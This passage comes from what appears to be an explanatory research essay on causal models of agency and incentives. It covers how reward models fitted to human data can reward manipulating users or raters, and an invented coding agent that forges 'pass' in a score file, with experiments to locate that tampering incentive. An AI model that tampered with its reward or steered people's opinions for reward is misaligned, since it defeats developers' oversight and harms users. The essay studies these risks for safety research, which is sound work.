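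The proof must also show that no other variable gets a label. If W is not a utility and is cut off from its children, changing its mechanism can't alter any agent's expected utility as long as the other mechanisms stay fixed. No agent then has a reason to change its decision rule, so W never gets an outgoing terminal edge. For variables that are not decisions, the proof relies instead on Assumption 4, which rules out their mechanisms responding in a way that looks purposeful.

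The first assumption also ensures that the colors are right. If one agent made two decisions that affected separate utilities, it could reason about each decision independently, and no experiment could distinguish it from two agents.

A weaker result holds for systems that don't meet all five assumptions. The algorithms still find a decision if the model includes its utility, or a variable between the decision and that utility, and if the experimenter can change that variable's mechanism in a way that alters the agent's best policy. The agent must also be able to respond to the change. But in these systems the algorithms may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

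Two further theorems show that the translations undo each other. Translating a game graph that satisfies the assumptions into a mechanized graph and back gives the same game graph. A researcher who has drawn a game graph can therefore work out which mechanism edges it implies and check them by experiment.

Translating a mechanized graph into a game graph and back recovers the original only under extra conditions. The mechanized graph must come from a game that satisfies the assumptions, and every mechanism with incoming edges must have at least one incoming edge that is terminal. The trembling mouse violates the second condition. A game graph can't show that anything other than a decision adapts, so T becomes an ordinary chance node. The first translation therefore loses the edge X̃ → T̃, and the reverse translation can't restore it. The same would happen to the edges into a reward model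 that developers fit to people's judgments.

### Systems that the algorithms get wrong

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and describe two systems that violate it. One is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a utility, but only the human knows what the human wants. The human acts, the robot observes the action and responds, and then each acts again. For example, a person might set out a teacup so that the robot makes tea instead of coffee.

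All four choices affect the shared utility, so each of the four decision rules has a terminal edge from the mechanism of that utility. These edges connect the human's decisions to the robot's, and the algorithm reports a single agent. If the robot manipulates the human's second choice, the merged graph represents this as one agent influencing its own later decision.

Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanized graph is correct and that the mistake comes from the coloring step. They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help separate the agents. An agent has sufficient recall if the edges among its own decision rules contain no cycle.

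In the other system, one agent's utility is not downstream of its decision. An inspector decides whether to check tickets on a train (A), and a passenger decides whether to buy a ticket (B) without knowing the inspector's choice. The inspector earns only a commission on each ticket sold. The passenger's utility depends on both choices, because traveling without a ticket leads to a fine if the inspector checks.

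If we hold the passenger's rule fixed, the inspector earns the same whether or not they check. No change to the other mechanisms will give them a reason to prefer either option, so there is no terminal edge into Ã. The algorithm labels both the inspector's choice and the commission as chance nodes and reports the passenger as the only agent.

Yet the inspector's rule does affect the commission, because passengers buy more tickets if they know that checks are frequent on a line. The effect runs from the inspector's rule to the passenger's rule, then to the passenger's choice and the commission (Ã → B̃ → B → U_A). Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude agents that exploit such a path, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which learning systems would do so. The question matters for reward tampering because developers, like the passengers, may respond to a policy rather than a single action, reviewing a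 system's behavior over many episodes and then revising its reward.

### The cost of a full sweep

Testing the object-level edges is relatively easy because the experimenter can run a trained policy many times. Testing the edges into a policy requires training again for each setting. If n other mechanisms might affect the policy and each has k settings, training once under every combination takes kⁿ runs, and the results contain every comparison needed to find the edges.

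For the mouse, testing two mechanisms at two settings each takes 4 runs. Testing ten mechanisms this way takes 1,024 runs, or about six weeks of continuous training at one hour per run. If the terminal labels require a third, structural setting, as they did for the mouse, the totals rise to 9 and 59,049 runs. Training is also partly random, so two runs with identical settings can produce different policies. An experimenter would have to repeat each run several times to tell a real response from noise.

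Showing that an edge exists can take far fewer runs than ruling one out, because the experimenter can stop as soon as changing one mechanism changes the policy. Ruling out an edge takes the whole sweep, since the effect might appear only at one setting of the other mechanisms. Someone who moved the cheese only while p was 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the cheese's location doesn't affect the mouse's policy. A developer who wants to show that a training process does not respond to how a reward tile works therefore has to run the whole sweep.

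A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked under a post by Zachary Kenton and colleagues how much computation the algorithm needs. Kenton replied that he hadn't considered it in great detail but thought the running time grew with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow at that rate, but for each pair, the algorithm as written also goes through the settings of all the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially.

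Kenton and colleagues mention faster discovery algorithms, which generally require stronger assumptions about the system. An experimenter could also reduce the work by combining several variables into one. Kenton expects that the experimenter could usually still tell whether the system contains any agent, but not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions. He had no results to support this.

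### Objections to the claim of discovery

The algorithms start from a list of variables already divided into object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who helped develop the graphical criterion for control incentives, objected in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues that a physical system does not come with such a division. The modeler has to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do so in practice.

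Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the formalism relies on the division. He pointed to the bandit construction, which derives the mechanisms from the object-level variables of a repeated game. He also argued that a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution, because humans who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes. He contrasted this with "proper agents", which don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

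His first point works well for a simulated training process, where episodes are clearly separated and the developers know which variables exist. It is less helpful with an unfamiliar system, because someone must first identify the object-level variables and decide what counts as one round of the game. The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* discusses this problem. Labeling a variable as the position of player 1 already assumes which agent it belongs to, so the post calls for methods that can find agents in raw, unlabeled data.

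Roman Leventov, another critic on the forum, denied that the algorithms are a valid way of discovering agents from data. He argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeler's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and people can observe it only through the variable it governs. Kenton and colleagues similarly advise modelers to include a variable or mechanism only if it is clear how to measure and change it. Applied strictly, this advice rules out many real-world systems.

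Leventov's other main objection is to the ban on arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms. A person who can reflect may change their policy after a single event, and other people who know this will plan for it. The formalism can describe such a person only if the modeler treats the change of mind as part of a more complicated fixed policy, or divides time so that the event falls in an earlier episode.

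Everitt responded to doubts about practicality by saying that the work mainly serves to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". After a reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments and real systems, he conceded that he had put this too strongly. What matters, he wrote, is that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this gives the concepts a definite meaning. He had never intended the diagrams for automatic discovery. The paper's examples are consistent with this, since Kenton and colleagues work out what the algorithms would find in systems whose structure the researchers already know.

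The published claim also became more guarded. In their August 2022 abstract, Kenton and colleagues announced the first causal discovery algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data". In the later journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), they claimed an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents", and added "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". By adding this, they conceded Carey's point that someone has to choose the variables first. The narrower claim about presence is also easier to defend if, as Kenton expects, combining variables can change the number of agents.

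A later forum comment praised the paper's conceptual contribution but raised two practical problems. One is that causal discovery tends not to work in noisy systems with many variables. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence. In it, language models acted as the experimenter and tried to recover a hidden, randomly generated causal model. In a version with six variables and no interventions, GPT-5.2 answered 92% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.471 on recovering the arrows, where 1 means finding every arrow and adding no false ones.

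The models recovered the structure more accurately when they combined observations with interventions, but even strong models struggled with interventions alone. They often stopped experimenting too early, and making them check their conclusions for consistency helped. These results reflect the models' skill as experimenters, so they don't show that leave-one-out discovery would fail if someone carried it out in full. They do suggest that language models could not yet carry it out reliably. The test also had no mechanism variables, and each intervention on such a variable would require a new training run.

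The commenter also objects on practical grounds to the assumption that agents play an equilibrium as soon as a mechanism changes. Kenton and colleagues consider this one of the more benign assumptions, but it is demanding for a trained network. If the mouse stops exploring too early after someone moves the cheese, it will keep going right, and the experimenter will miss the edge Ũ → D̃. The experimenter could also infer an edge that doesn't exist if training settles on a different policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. The commenter thought a weaker assumption might be enough. Such an assumption could be stated using Hammond and colleagues' rationality relations, which can list the policies a training process might return, but the correctness proof does not cover them.

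The same commenter objected that the labels are all-or-nothing. One small response at one setting is enough to make a variable a decision, and the graph doesn't show how strong the response was. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead proposes a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, of how far a system is directed toward a given utility function. It doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, and it is zero for variables that the system can't influence.

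Any policy is optimal for some utility function if we can invent one to fit it. The measure avoids this problem by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the states of the environment, and not on the system's own actions. The paper includes small experiments that measure the goal-directedness of various policies in simple reinforcement learning environments. The measure takes the causal graph as given, so it does not replace the discovery algorithms. A planned extension would use utility functions that depend on a network's internal states, so the measurement would be based on more than behavior.

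## Reward models as mechanisms that depend on people and data

Translating the trembling mouse's graph into an influence diagram lost an edge, which was harmless because the trembling affected nothing. Losing such an edge matters more when the reward adapts, as it does when developers fit a reward model to data about people. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which losing the edge changes the conclusion about whether a system is safe.

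### Predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* considers an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The algorithm has a model (M) of the user's initial opinions (H₁). The posts it picks (D) may change those opinions, and the changed opinions (H₂) affect the clicks (U). The path D → H₂ → U allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found similar behavior in simulation, where a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably.

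As a remedy, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The reward U now has arrows only from D and M. Since H₂ no longer leads to U, the algorithm has no incentive to control the user's opinions, according to the graphical criterion. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it should pick posts that the user likes.

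Kenton and colleagues ask how the developers obtained the prediction formula (Ũ). If the developers fitted it to records of past users, a change in how people react to posts (H̃₂) would change the records and therefore the formula. The formula determines which policy training produces (D̃). The mechanized graph then contains the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, which the influence diagram does not show.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm shows each user ten posts, either all moderate or all partisan. Users click on each moderate post with probability 0.5 and on each of the first two partisan posts with probability 0.4. Those two posts shift the users' opinions, so they click on each of the other eight with probability 0.9. A moderate series gets 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks on average, and a partisan series gets 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.9 = 8. If the posts did not change users' opinions, the partisan series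 would get only 10 × 0.4 = 4.

One team trains its predictor on logs of complete series. Another team shows single posts to new users, whose opinions the posts have not yet influenced, and trains its predictor only on their clicks. This second team scores a series by adding up the predictions for its ten posts. The table gives each predictor's scores and the series that a policy trained on those scores would show.

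| Predictor | When posts sway users | When posts no longer sway users |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from logs | Moderate 5, partisan 8: show partisan posts | Moderate 5, partisan 4: show moderate posts |
| Fixed before any influence | Moderate 5, partisan 4: show moderate posts | Moderate 5, partisan 4: show moderate posts |

The right-hand column covers the case where the first team collects new logs and retrains its predictor and policy. The first team's policy changes because users have become harder to sway, while the second team's policy stays the same.

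Within a single session, the ordinary definition of a control incentive gives the same result for both teams. If someone prevents one user's opinions from shifting, the log-trained predictor still gives a partisan series a score of 8, so H₂ has no effect on the reward. But the score is 8 only because partisan posts swayed earlier users. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that the first system influences people in a goal-directed way, because its policy adapts to how its recommendations change them.

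Freezing the first team's predictor would not solve the problem, because the influence on users is already in the training data. If users later became harder to sway, the frozen predictor would still favor partisan posts, which would then get 4 clicks instead of the predicted 8.

### When to trust the influence diagram

Both teams could draw the same influence diagram, so no method that uses only the diagram can tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming edges. They say the example casts doubt on several earlier applications of the method, including the 2021 analysis of reward tampering.

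The gridworld of rocks and diamonds meets the condition because a fixed formula turns tiles and objects into reward, so the conclusion about its parameter tiles holds. If the developers had fitted the formula to users' past judgments, they would also have needed to ask what influenced those judgments.

The condition is related to a common assumption in causal modeling, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one variable's mechanism leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high-altitude land they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Researchers can therefore learn the law in one country and use it in another.

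Agents break both parts of the principle. Moving the mouse's cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and watching which way a well-trained mouse goes gives evidence about where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn against assuming independence in data from human societies or from reinforcement learning agents during training. Their correctness theorem needs only the weaker assumption that terminal edges lead only into decision rules. The edge H̃₂ → Ũ is compatible with that assumption because it isn't terminal. Predicted clicks have no further effects in the graph, so the predictor can't be adapting in order to produce any.

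Taken literally, the condition also rejects some harmless systems. If people came to like partisan posts for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, the second team would get a different predictor when it collected new data. Its prediction mechanism therefore also has an incoming edge, from the users' original opinions. But the recommendations can't affect those opinions, so this edge gives the algorithm no incentive to manipulate users. An incoming edge is a reason to investigate how a reward model was produced, but is not proof of a bad incentive.

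### A differently built predictor

*Agent Incentives* anticipated part of this objection. It warned that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click on, without "baking in" the effects of earlier posts, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. Kenton and colleagues accept that the original proposal probably meant this kind of predictor, but they object that the influence diagram leaves this ambiguous.

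Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Examples are a user's opinions and the implementation of a reward function. In their construction, the agent should maximize only its effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate part.

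To score an action a, the developers choose a default action ā and work out the values that the delicate variables Z would take under it, written Z_ā. They then calculate the reward for a with Z set to those values:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā).

If we leave the user's opinions in the example as they were at the start, a partisan series scores 4 and a moderate series scores 5, so the algorithm gains nothing by changing the user's mind.

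The agent can still respond to changes it did not seek. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues score each action as if the person stayed on the path, so their agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, their agent takes the short path.

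They propose three ways to choose the values of Z. The simplest keeps Z at its current value, which is how they interpret both the frozen model of user preferences and the gridworld agent that judges future states by its current reward function. Another uses a rule for how Z normally changes. The method they consider most principled simulates what would happen to Z under a trusted default policy. In every case, the incentive returns if the chosen values depend on the action the agent is evaluating.

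The third method complicates the test suggested by the recommender example. Suppose the default policy shows random posts, which also change people's opinions. A change in how easily posts sway users would then change the simulated opinions, the scores and the trained policy. This would create a path from H̃₂ to D̃ even though the algorithm gains no reward from the opinion changes its own posts cause. The path shows that the policy depends on how people change, but an analyst still has to find out why it does.

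This construction requires the developers to have a causal graph of the system and some way to observe the delicate variables, which is hard when these are beliefs. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral choice. Experiments alone cannot generally identify the required quantities for effects that extend beyond one time step, so the developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

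Even when these requirements are met, the result is safe only if accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability, and they tested a system without it. In their simulation, neural networks recommended articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in the topics they saw. Training periodically copied the networks with the best scores and discarded those with the worst. Calculating the scores with a path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent when recommendations were random, because the new objective removed a reason to steer users but did not stop the articles from changing their interests.

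Armstrong and Gorman had already raised a related objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). Their example is an algorithm that matches players in a mobile game and earns reward when players buy items. Losing to an opponent with an expensive sword may teach a player something true about the game and also make them overvalue the sword. If the two effects are related, removing the reward for one may leave a reward for the other, and the algorithm may behave much as if it were manipulating the player. In reply, the researchers who had proposed the control incentive agreed that its absence does not rule out influence. They had adopted the longer name "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect.

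Getting suitable training data for the predictor is also difficult. Carey and colleagues suggested either assuming that posts don't affect one another or training the predictor on one post per user. A commenter under Armstrong and Gorman's post replied that posts do affect one another in practice, and that using one post per user severely limits the training data. Combining many users' clicks would provide more data but make it hard to separate people's original opinions from those the system had influenced. Developers would therefore have to give up some performance to get the predictor that the safety argument depends on.

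### Language models trained on human feedback

Developers who train a language model on human feedback face the same problem. In the simplest procedure, they fit the reward model once to people's ratings of an earlier model's answers, then use it to train the policy.

The four mechanisms that matter here are rater behavior (how people turn an answer into a rating), data collection (the choice of prompts, answers and raters), the reward model and the policy. To decide which edges to draw between them, we can imagine changing one mechanism at a time and retraining the system, as Ward, Everitt and colleagues do in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group.

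| Mechanism edge | Reward model trained once | Reward model retrained on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater behavior → reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Data collection → reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model → policy | Yes | Yes |
| Policy → reward model | No | Yes |
| Policy → rater behavior | No | If raters adapt to the system |

This graph has no direct edge from rater behavior to the policy, because a change in how raters behave affects reinforcement learning only by changing the reward model. Ward and colleagues do draw a direct edge from people's feedback to the mechanism behind the network's internal activity, because their graph has no separate reward model between the two.

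Even a reward model trained only once fails the condition for trusting the influence diagram. No human reads the answers during reinforcement learning, so the diagram has no path from an answer through a rater to the reward. But suppose a confident tone made raters overlook mistakes in earlier answers. The reward model will score confident answers highly, and training will tend to produce them. This tendency would weaken if raters learned to ignore tone and the developers collected new ratings and retrained the reward model and the policy. The policy therefore depends on how easily answers sway raters, just as the first team's recommendations depended on how easily posts swayed users.

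The second team's solution is hard to apply here. A rater has to read an answer before judging it, so the same text can both inform and mislead them. Ward and colleagues give the example of a credible-sounding summary that earns a good rating despite missing key points. They note that the incentive to influence people exists even in a single interaction. Developers can show each answer to a new rater, but they can't get the rater's opinion of an answer before it has affected the rater.

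Retraining the reward model adds an edge in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reward model. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers. The policy learns to write them, raters mark them down, and the next reward model corrects the mistake. That reward model then affects the next policy. In time order, these effects form a chain from one round to the next. Merging the rounds, as in the bandit construction, turns the chain into a cycle, so the two mechanisms may have more than one stable combination.

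Such corrections can work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of human feedback and retraining on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark. Policies tended to exploit the reward model's errors less over successive rounds, as the reward models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences, but the gains diminished over time. Starting each round from the original base policy was robust but limited optimization, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early mistakes. These results concern errors in predicting preferences, but if a policy changes the preferences themselves, a more accurate reward model may learn the changes too.

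People may also change how they give feedback because they know the system learns from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers users who try to steer an algorithm by engaging only with certain content. They can also steer it the wrong way by spending time on content of little lasting value to them. Such users' behavior depends on how the system responds, so the graph would need an additional edge into rater behavior. Such dependence seems more likely when feedback comes from regular users than from paid raters who follow fixed instructions.

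Retraining also makes feedback tampering possible at the object level, because an answer in one round can influence a rater, whose judgment affects the next reward model and therefore later rewards. Training directly favors answers that would improve later scores if it optimizes total reward across rounds, but not if each round rewards answers only by the current reward model's scores.

### The missing criterion for dependent mechanisms

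Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanized graphs could support a more general test for incentives, one that allows mechanisms to depend on each other. They leave this test for future work, and nobody appears to have published one as of October 2026.

The closest recent work is *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026). They return to the actor-critic system, in which the usual criterion misses the system's joint incentive to influence the state. They replace the detailed model with a simpler one that makes the same predictions. The simpler model is valid if intervening on the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the simpler model. They prove that a one-step actor-critic system has a valid simpler model with a single agent that maximizes the true reward. In that model,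 a path runs from the action through the state to the reward, so the usual criterion finds the incentive.

The same idea seems to work for the invented recommender. The first team's predictor and policy together choose whichever series gets more actual clicks, both when posts sway users and when they don't. We can therefore treat them as one agent that maximizes actual clicks and has an incentive to control opinions. The second team's system doesn't fit this description because it shows moderate posts even when partisan ones would get more clicks. But someone would have to construct and check a simpler model for each real system. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a framework that better handles dependent mechanisms to future work.

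Researchers still use the ordinary criterion. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a training method that optimizes only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. It proves that the resulting agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive on all of them. However, if developers fitted the approval rule to records of how earlier actions turned out, the rule would depend on the mechanisms that produce later states, and the influence diagram would not show that dependence.

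## Two tests for where a tampering incentive lies

Experiments can help locate a tampering incentive in a particular system, even without a general criterion for dependent mechanisms. In the retraining test, an experimenter changes how often tampering increases reward, trains again, and checks whether the policy differs. In the fixed-weights test, the experimenter makes the change after training, so information about it can reach the policy only through its inputs. An invented example that follows the definitions of Kenton and colleagues illustrates both tests.

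### Work or tamper

In each episode, a coding agent receives a programming task. A scoring program tests the agent's code and writes "pass" or "fail" to a score file. The training program then reads the file and gives a reward of 1 for "pass" and 0 for "fail".

If the agent works on the task, its code passes with probability 0.6. The agent can also skip the task and change the file to "pass". A backup system sometimes restores the original file before the training program reads it, so the forgery survives only with probability t. Otherwise, the reward is 0, because the agent has written no code. The agent can't observe t before it chooses.

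| Object-level variable | Object-level parents | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| D: work or tamper | none | D̃: the policy |
| C: whether the agent's code passes | D | C̃: the success rate of working, 0.6 |
| F: whether a forged "pass" survives | D | F̃: the survival rate of forgeries, t |
| R: the reward | C and F | R̃: the rule that pays 1 for any "pass", real or forged |

The path D → F → R allows an instrumental control incentive on the score file. Everitt and colleagues make no detailed assumptions about what kind of agent can exploit such a path, and they leave open whether the agent has to reason about causes. The path is therefore consistent with both a policy that edits the file out of habit and one that edits it to get the reward.

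### The retraining test

The experimenter trains the agent with t = 0.9, then trains it again from the same starting weights with t = 0.1 and everything else unchanged. In the first run, tampering earns 0.9 on average and working earns 0.6, so an ideal optimizer produces a policy that tampers. In the second run, tampering earns only 0.1, so the optimizer produces a policy that works. Changing F̃ changed D̃, so there is a mechanism edge F̃ → D̃.

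The two values of t have to lie on opposite sides of 0.6, or the policy will be the same both times.

To find out whether the optimizer favors forgery for its own sake, the experimenter stops the forgery from affecting the reward and repeats the comparison. For example, the training program could ignore the score file and give a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Working and tampering then both have an expected reward of 0.5 for every t, so an ideal optimizer has no incentive to respond to t. The edge F̃ → D̃ is therefore instrumental, not terminal. The incentive to respond to t also disappears under a less drastic change, in which the training program rewards only real passes, because working then has an expected reward of 0.6 and tampering has 0, whatever the value of t.

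The edge from the reward rule, R̃ → D̃, is terminal. When t = 0.9, a rule that rewards any "pass" produces a tampering policy, while a rule that rewards only real passes produces a working one. The reward has no further effects in the graph that could explain this change in policy.

Real training processes are not perfect optimizers. We could describe a weaker optimizer, in the terms of Hammond and colleagues, by a rationality relation that lists every policy within 0.3 of the highest expected reward. At t = 0.9, always working qualifies because it earns 0.6 and the maximum is 0.9. At t = 0.1, always working still qualifies, but always tampering no longer does. The list of possible policies has changed, so the edge exists, but one training run at each value of t could produce a working policy both times.

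The result also depends on where training starts. If the experimenter continues training the tampering policy at t = 0.1 instead of training from scratch, the agent may never try working, like the mouse that stops exploring too early.

### The fixed-weights test

The experimenter now takes the policy that training produced at t = 0.9, freezes its weights, and lowers t to 0.1. Each task comes with a note such as "Backups now restore nine out of ten edited score files." The note, which was blank throughout training, is another object-level variable, N, with an arrow into D.

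For the training process, this is a post-policy intervention, because the weights can no longer change in response. The intervention can affect the policy's behavior only through the arrow N → D. The table compares the average rewards of three policies that training might have produced.

| Policy | Training: t = 0.9, no note | Test: t = 0.1, accurate note | Control: t = 0.9, accurate note |
|---|---|---|---|
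| Ignores notes | Tampers, 0.9 | Tampers, 0.1 | Tampers, 0.9 |
| Works whenever there is a note | Tampers, 0.9 | Works, 0.6 | Works, 0.6 |
| Uses the number in the note | Tampers, 0.9 | Works, 0.6 | Tampers, 0.9 |

All three earn the same reward during training, so the reward can't determine which one emerges. That depends on other things, such as what the network learned before this training and how it generalizes.

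The control is necessary because a policy might stop tampering for reasons unrelated to t. A note about backups could act as a reminder that someone is watching or that the developers disapprove of edits. A policy that responds to the stated survival rate should keep tampering when a note of the same length and neutral tone gives a rate of 90%.

The experimenter can also run the test in the opposite direction, starting with a policy trained at t = 0.1, which does the task instead of tampering. If it begins to tamper after reading that nine out of ten forgeries now survive, its good behavior depended on tampering earning less reward than doing the task.

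### Why the note has to be unfamiliar

Suppose instead that every training episode had included an accurate note giving the value of t, which was 0.9 in half of the episodes and 0.1 in the other half. Always tampering would earn 0.5 on average, and always working would earn 0.6. Tampering when the note gave 0.9 and working when it gave 0.1 would earn an average of (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. An ideal optimizer would therefore produce a policy that uses the notes in this way.

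That policy would pass the fixed-weights test, but we would learn little from the result. Training had already rewarded the correct response to each note, so the policy could be following two habits instead of one. Similarly, a thermostat responds to the temperature because its designers built in that response. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the thermostat will not adapt if someone changes the heater to cool the room.

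A better note describes a change that training never rewarded the policy for responding to. The experimenter could supply a log in which 3 of the last 30 forgeries survived, so that the policy has to work out the rate. The experimenter could also change a different mechanism. For example, if a note states that new tools have raised the success rate of working to 0.95, a policy that tampers for reward should start working even though t is still 0.9.

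A note can be more or less unfamiliar. A language model is pretrained on a lot of text about backups and file permissions before it is trained on coding tasks. The test still works, because learning from text how backups work is different from being rewarded for acting on a note about them. But an experimenter who doesn't know what was in the training data can't be sure that a response is new.

### Habit and reason

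*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines more precisely what it means to act for a reason. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

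Applied to the coding agent at t = 0.9, the definition separates three effects of tampering:

- The reward. If working were guaranteed to bring the reward whenever tampering would, working would be at least as good, so the agent intends to get the reward.
- The forged file. If a "pass" appeared in the file in those same cases even when the agent worked, working would earn at least 0.9. The agent therefore also intends the forgery, as a means.
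- An entry in the system log. Suppose every edit leaves one. Guaranteeing the entry would leave the reward for working at 0.6, so the entry is only a side effect.

These results hold for an agent that tampers to get reward, but a policy that tampers out of habit would keep tampering even if all three guarantees held.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so we can't use the influence diagram to tell them apart and have to look at behavior. They also show that we can infer an agent's intentions from its behavior if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts only to gain utility, but a trained network may not meet either condition.

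A policy could fail the fixed-weights test because it misread the note or did not believe it. Intention depends on what the agent believes, so such a policy could still be tampering for reward. The experimenter can check for this by asking the policy how likely a forgery is to survive. If it answers "10%" and then edits the file anyway, habit becomes a more plausible explanation.

The policy might also tamper for several reasons. Suppose it values reward but also values avoiding work at 0.55. At t = 0.1, tampering is worth 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 and working is worth 0.6, so the policy keeps tampering after reading the note. At t = 0, tampering would be worth only 0.55, and the policy would switch to working. An experimenter who tried only t = 0.1 would mistake this policy for one that tampers out of habit.

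### Four possible results

Since either test can come out either way, there are four combinations.

| Location of the incentive | Retraining test | Fixed-weights test | Plausible system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process only | Policy changes | Behavior stays the same | A small network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, which can't interpret notes |
| Policy only | Policy stays the same | Behavior adapts | A language model trained only to imitate text, some of it by people who chase high scores |
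| Both | Policy changes | Behavior adapts | A language model with further reinforcement learning on tasks that have a loophole |
| Neither | Policy stays the same | Behavior stays the same | A network trained to imitate engineers whose routine cleanup happens to reset the score file to "pass" |

The network in the last row shows that a system can forge a score without any incentive to do so. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock greatly reduces the flow of water, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

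The combination in the third row has become a practical concern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents the process that scores it and directly targets that process's judgments. The paper cites earlier reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning makes an incentive in the policy more plausible but doesn't prove that one exists, because the reasoning could also be a learned habit of writing about graders.

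Where the incentive lies determines which repairs will work. If it lies only in the training process, closing the loophole after training makes tampering fail, but the policy keeps editing the file and leaves the tasks undone. Retraining with the loophole closed, or with a reward that counts only real passes, produces a policy that does the tasks.

If the incentive lies only in the policy, closing the loophole changes the policy's behavior, provided that information about the change reaches it. The policy may then tamper in another way once it has information about one that yields reward. Changing the reward and repeating the original training would not change the policy, because the language model in the table learned by imitation, without any reward. The developers would have to change the text it imitates or add another kind of training.

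If both the training process and the learned policy have the incentive, a successful repair can mislead the developers. Retraining at t = 0.1 produces a policy that does the work instead of tampering, but it could be doing so out of habit or because tampering rarely increases its reward. In the second case, it would go back to tampering if t rose. To find out which is true, the developers need to repeat the fixed-weights test on the new policy with a note that gives a high survival rate.

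If neither the training process nor the learned policy has the incentive, closing the loophole protects the score file but does not stop the cleanup. Retraining with a different reward has no effect either, because imitation does not use the reward. To stop the cleanup, the developers have to correct the demonstrations.

### What remains in dispute

Researchers disagree about which of these rows describes real systems and, to some extent, about whether the rows are well defined. One question is whether a fixed policy adapts at all. Kenton and colleagues think policies learned through reinforcement learning generally don't. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group,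 since people can teach them some things in the prompt. The two works share three authors, and their claims are compatible if most fixed policies can't adapt but some language models can.

A fixed policy that adapts may be adapting to something other than reward. A coding agent that stops tampering when forgeries rarely survive might be seeking the reward, or it might be seeking a score file that reads "pass". A different note could separate these goals: "Edited score files now always survive, but the reward comes from a separate copy." An agent that seeks reward should start working, while one that seeks a file reading "pass" should keep editing it. Like the retraining test, this note cuts the link between forgery and reward, but it does so through the policy's inputs. After training, there may be no reward, in which case 0.1 and 0.6 are only scores that the experimenter calculates.

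The forum post *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* discusses an influential argument that trained systems don't optimize reward. Its author accepts the narrower claim that running a policy trained by current methods may, but doesn't necessarily, give a system that acts to maximize the reward function.

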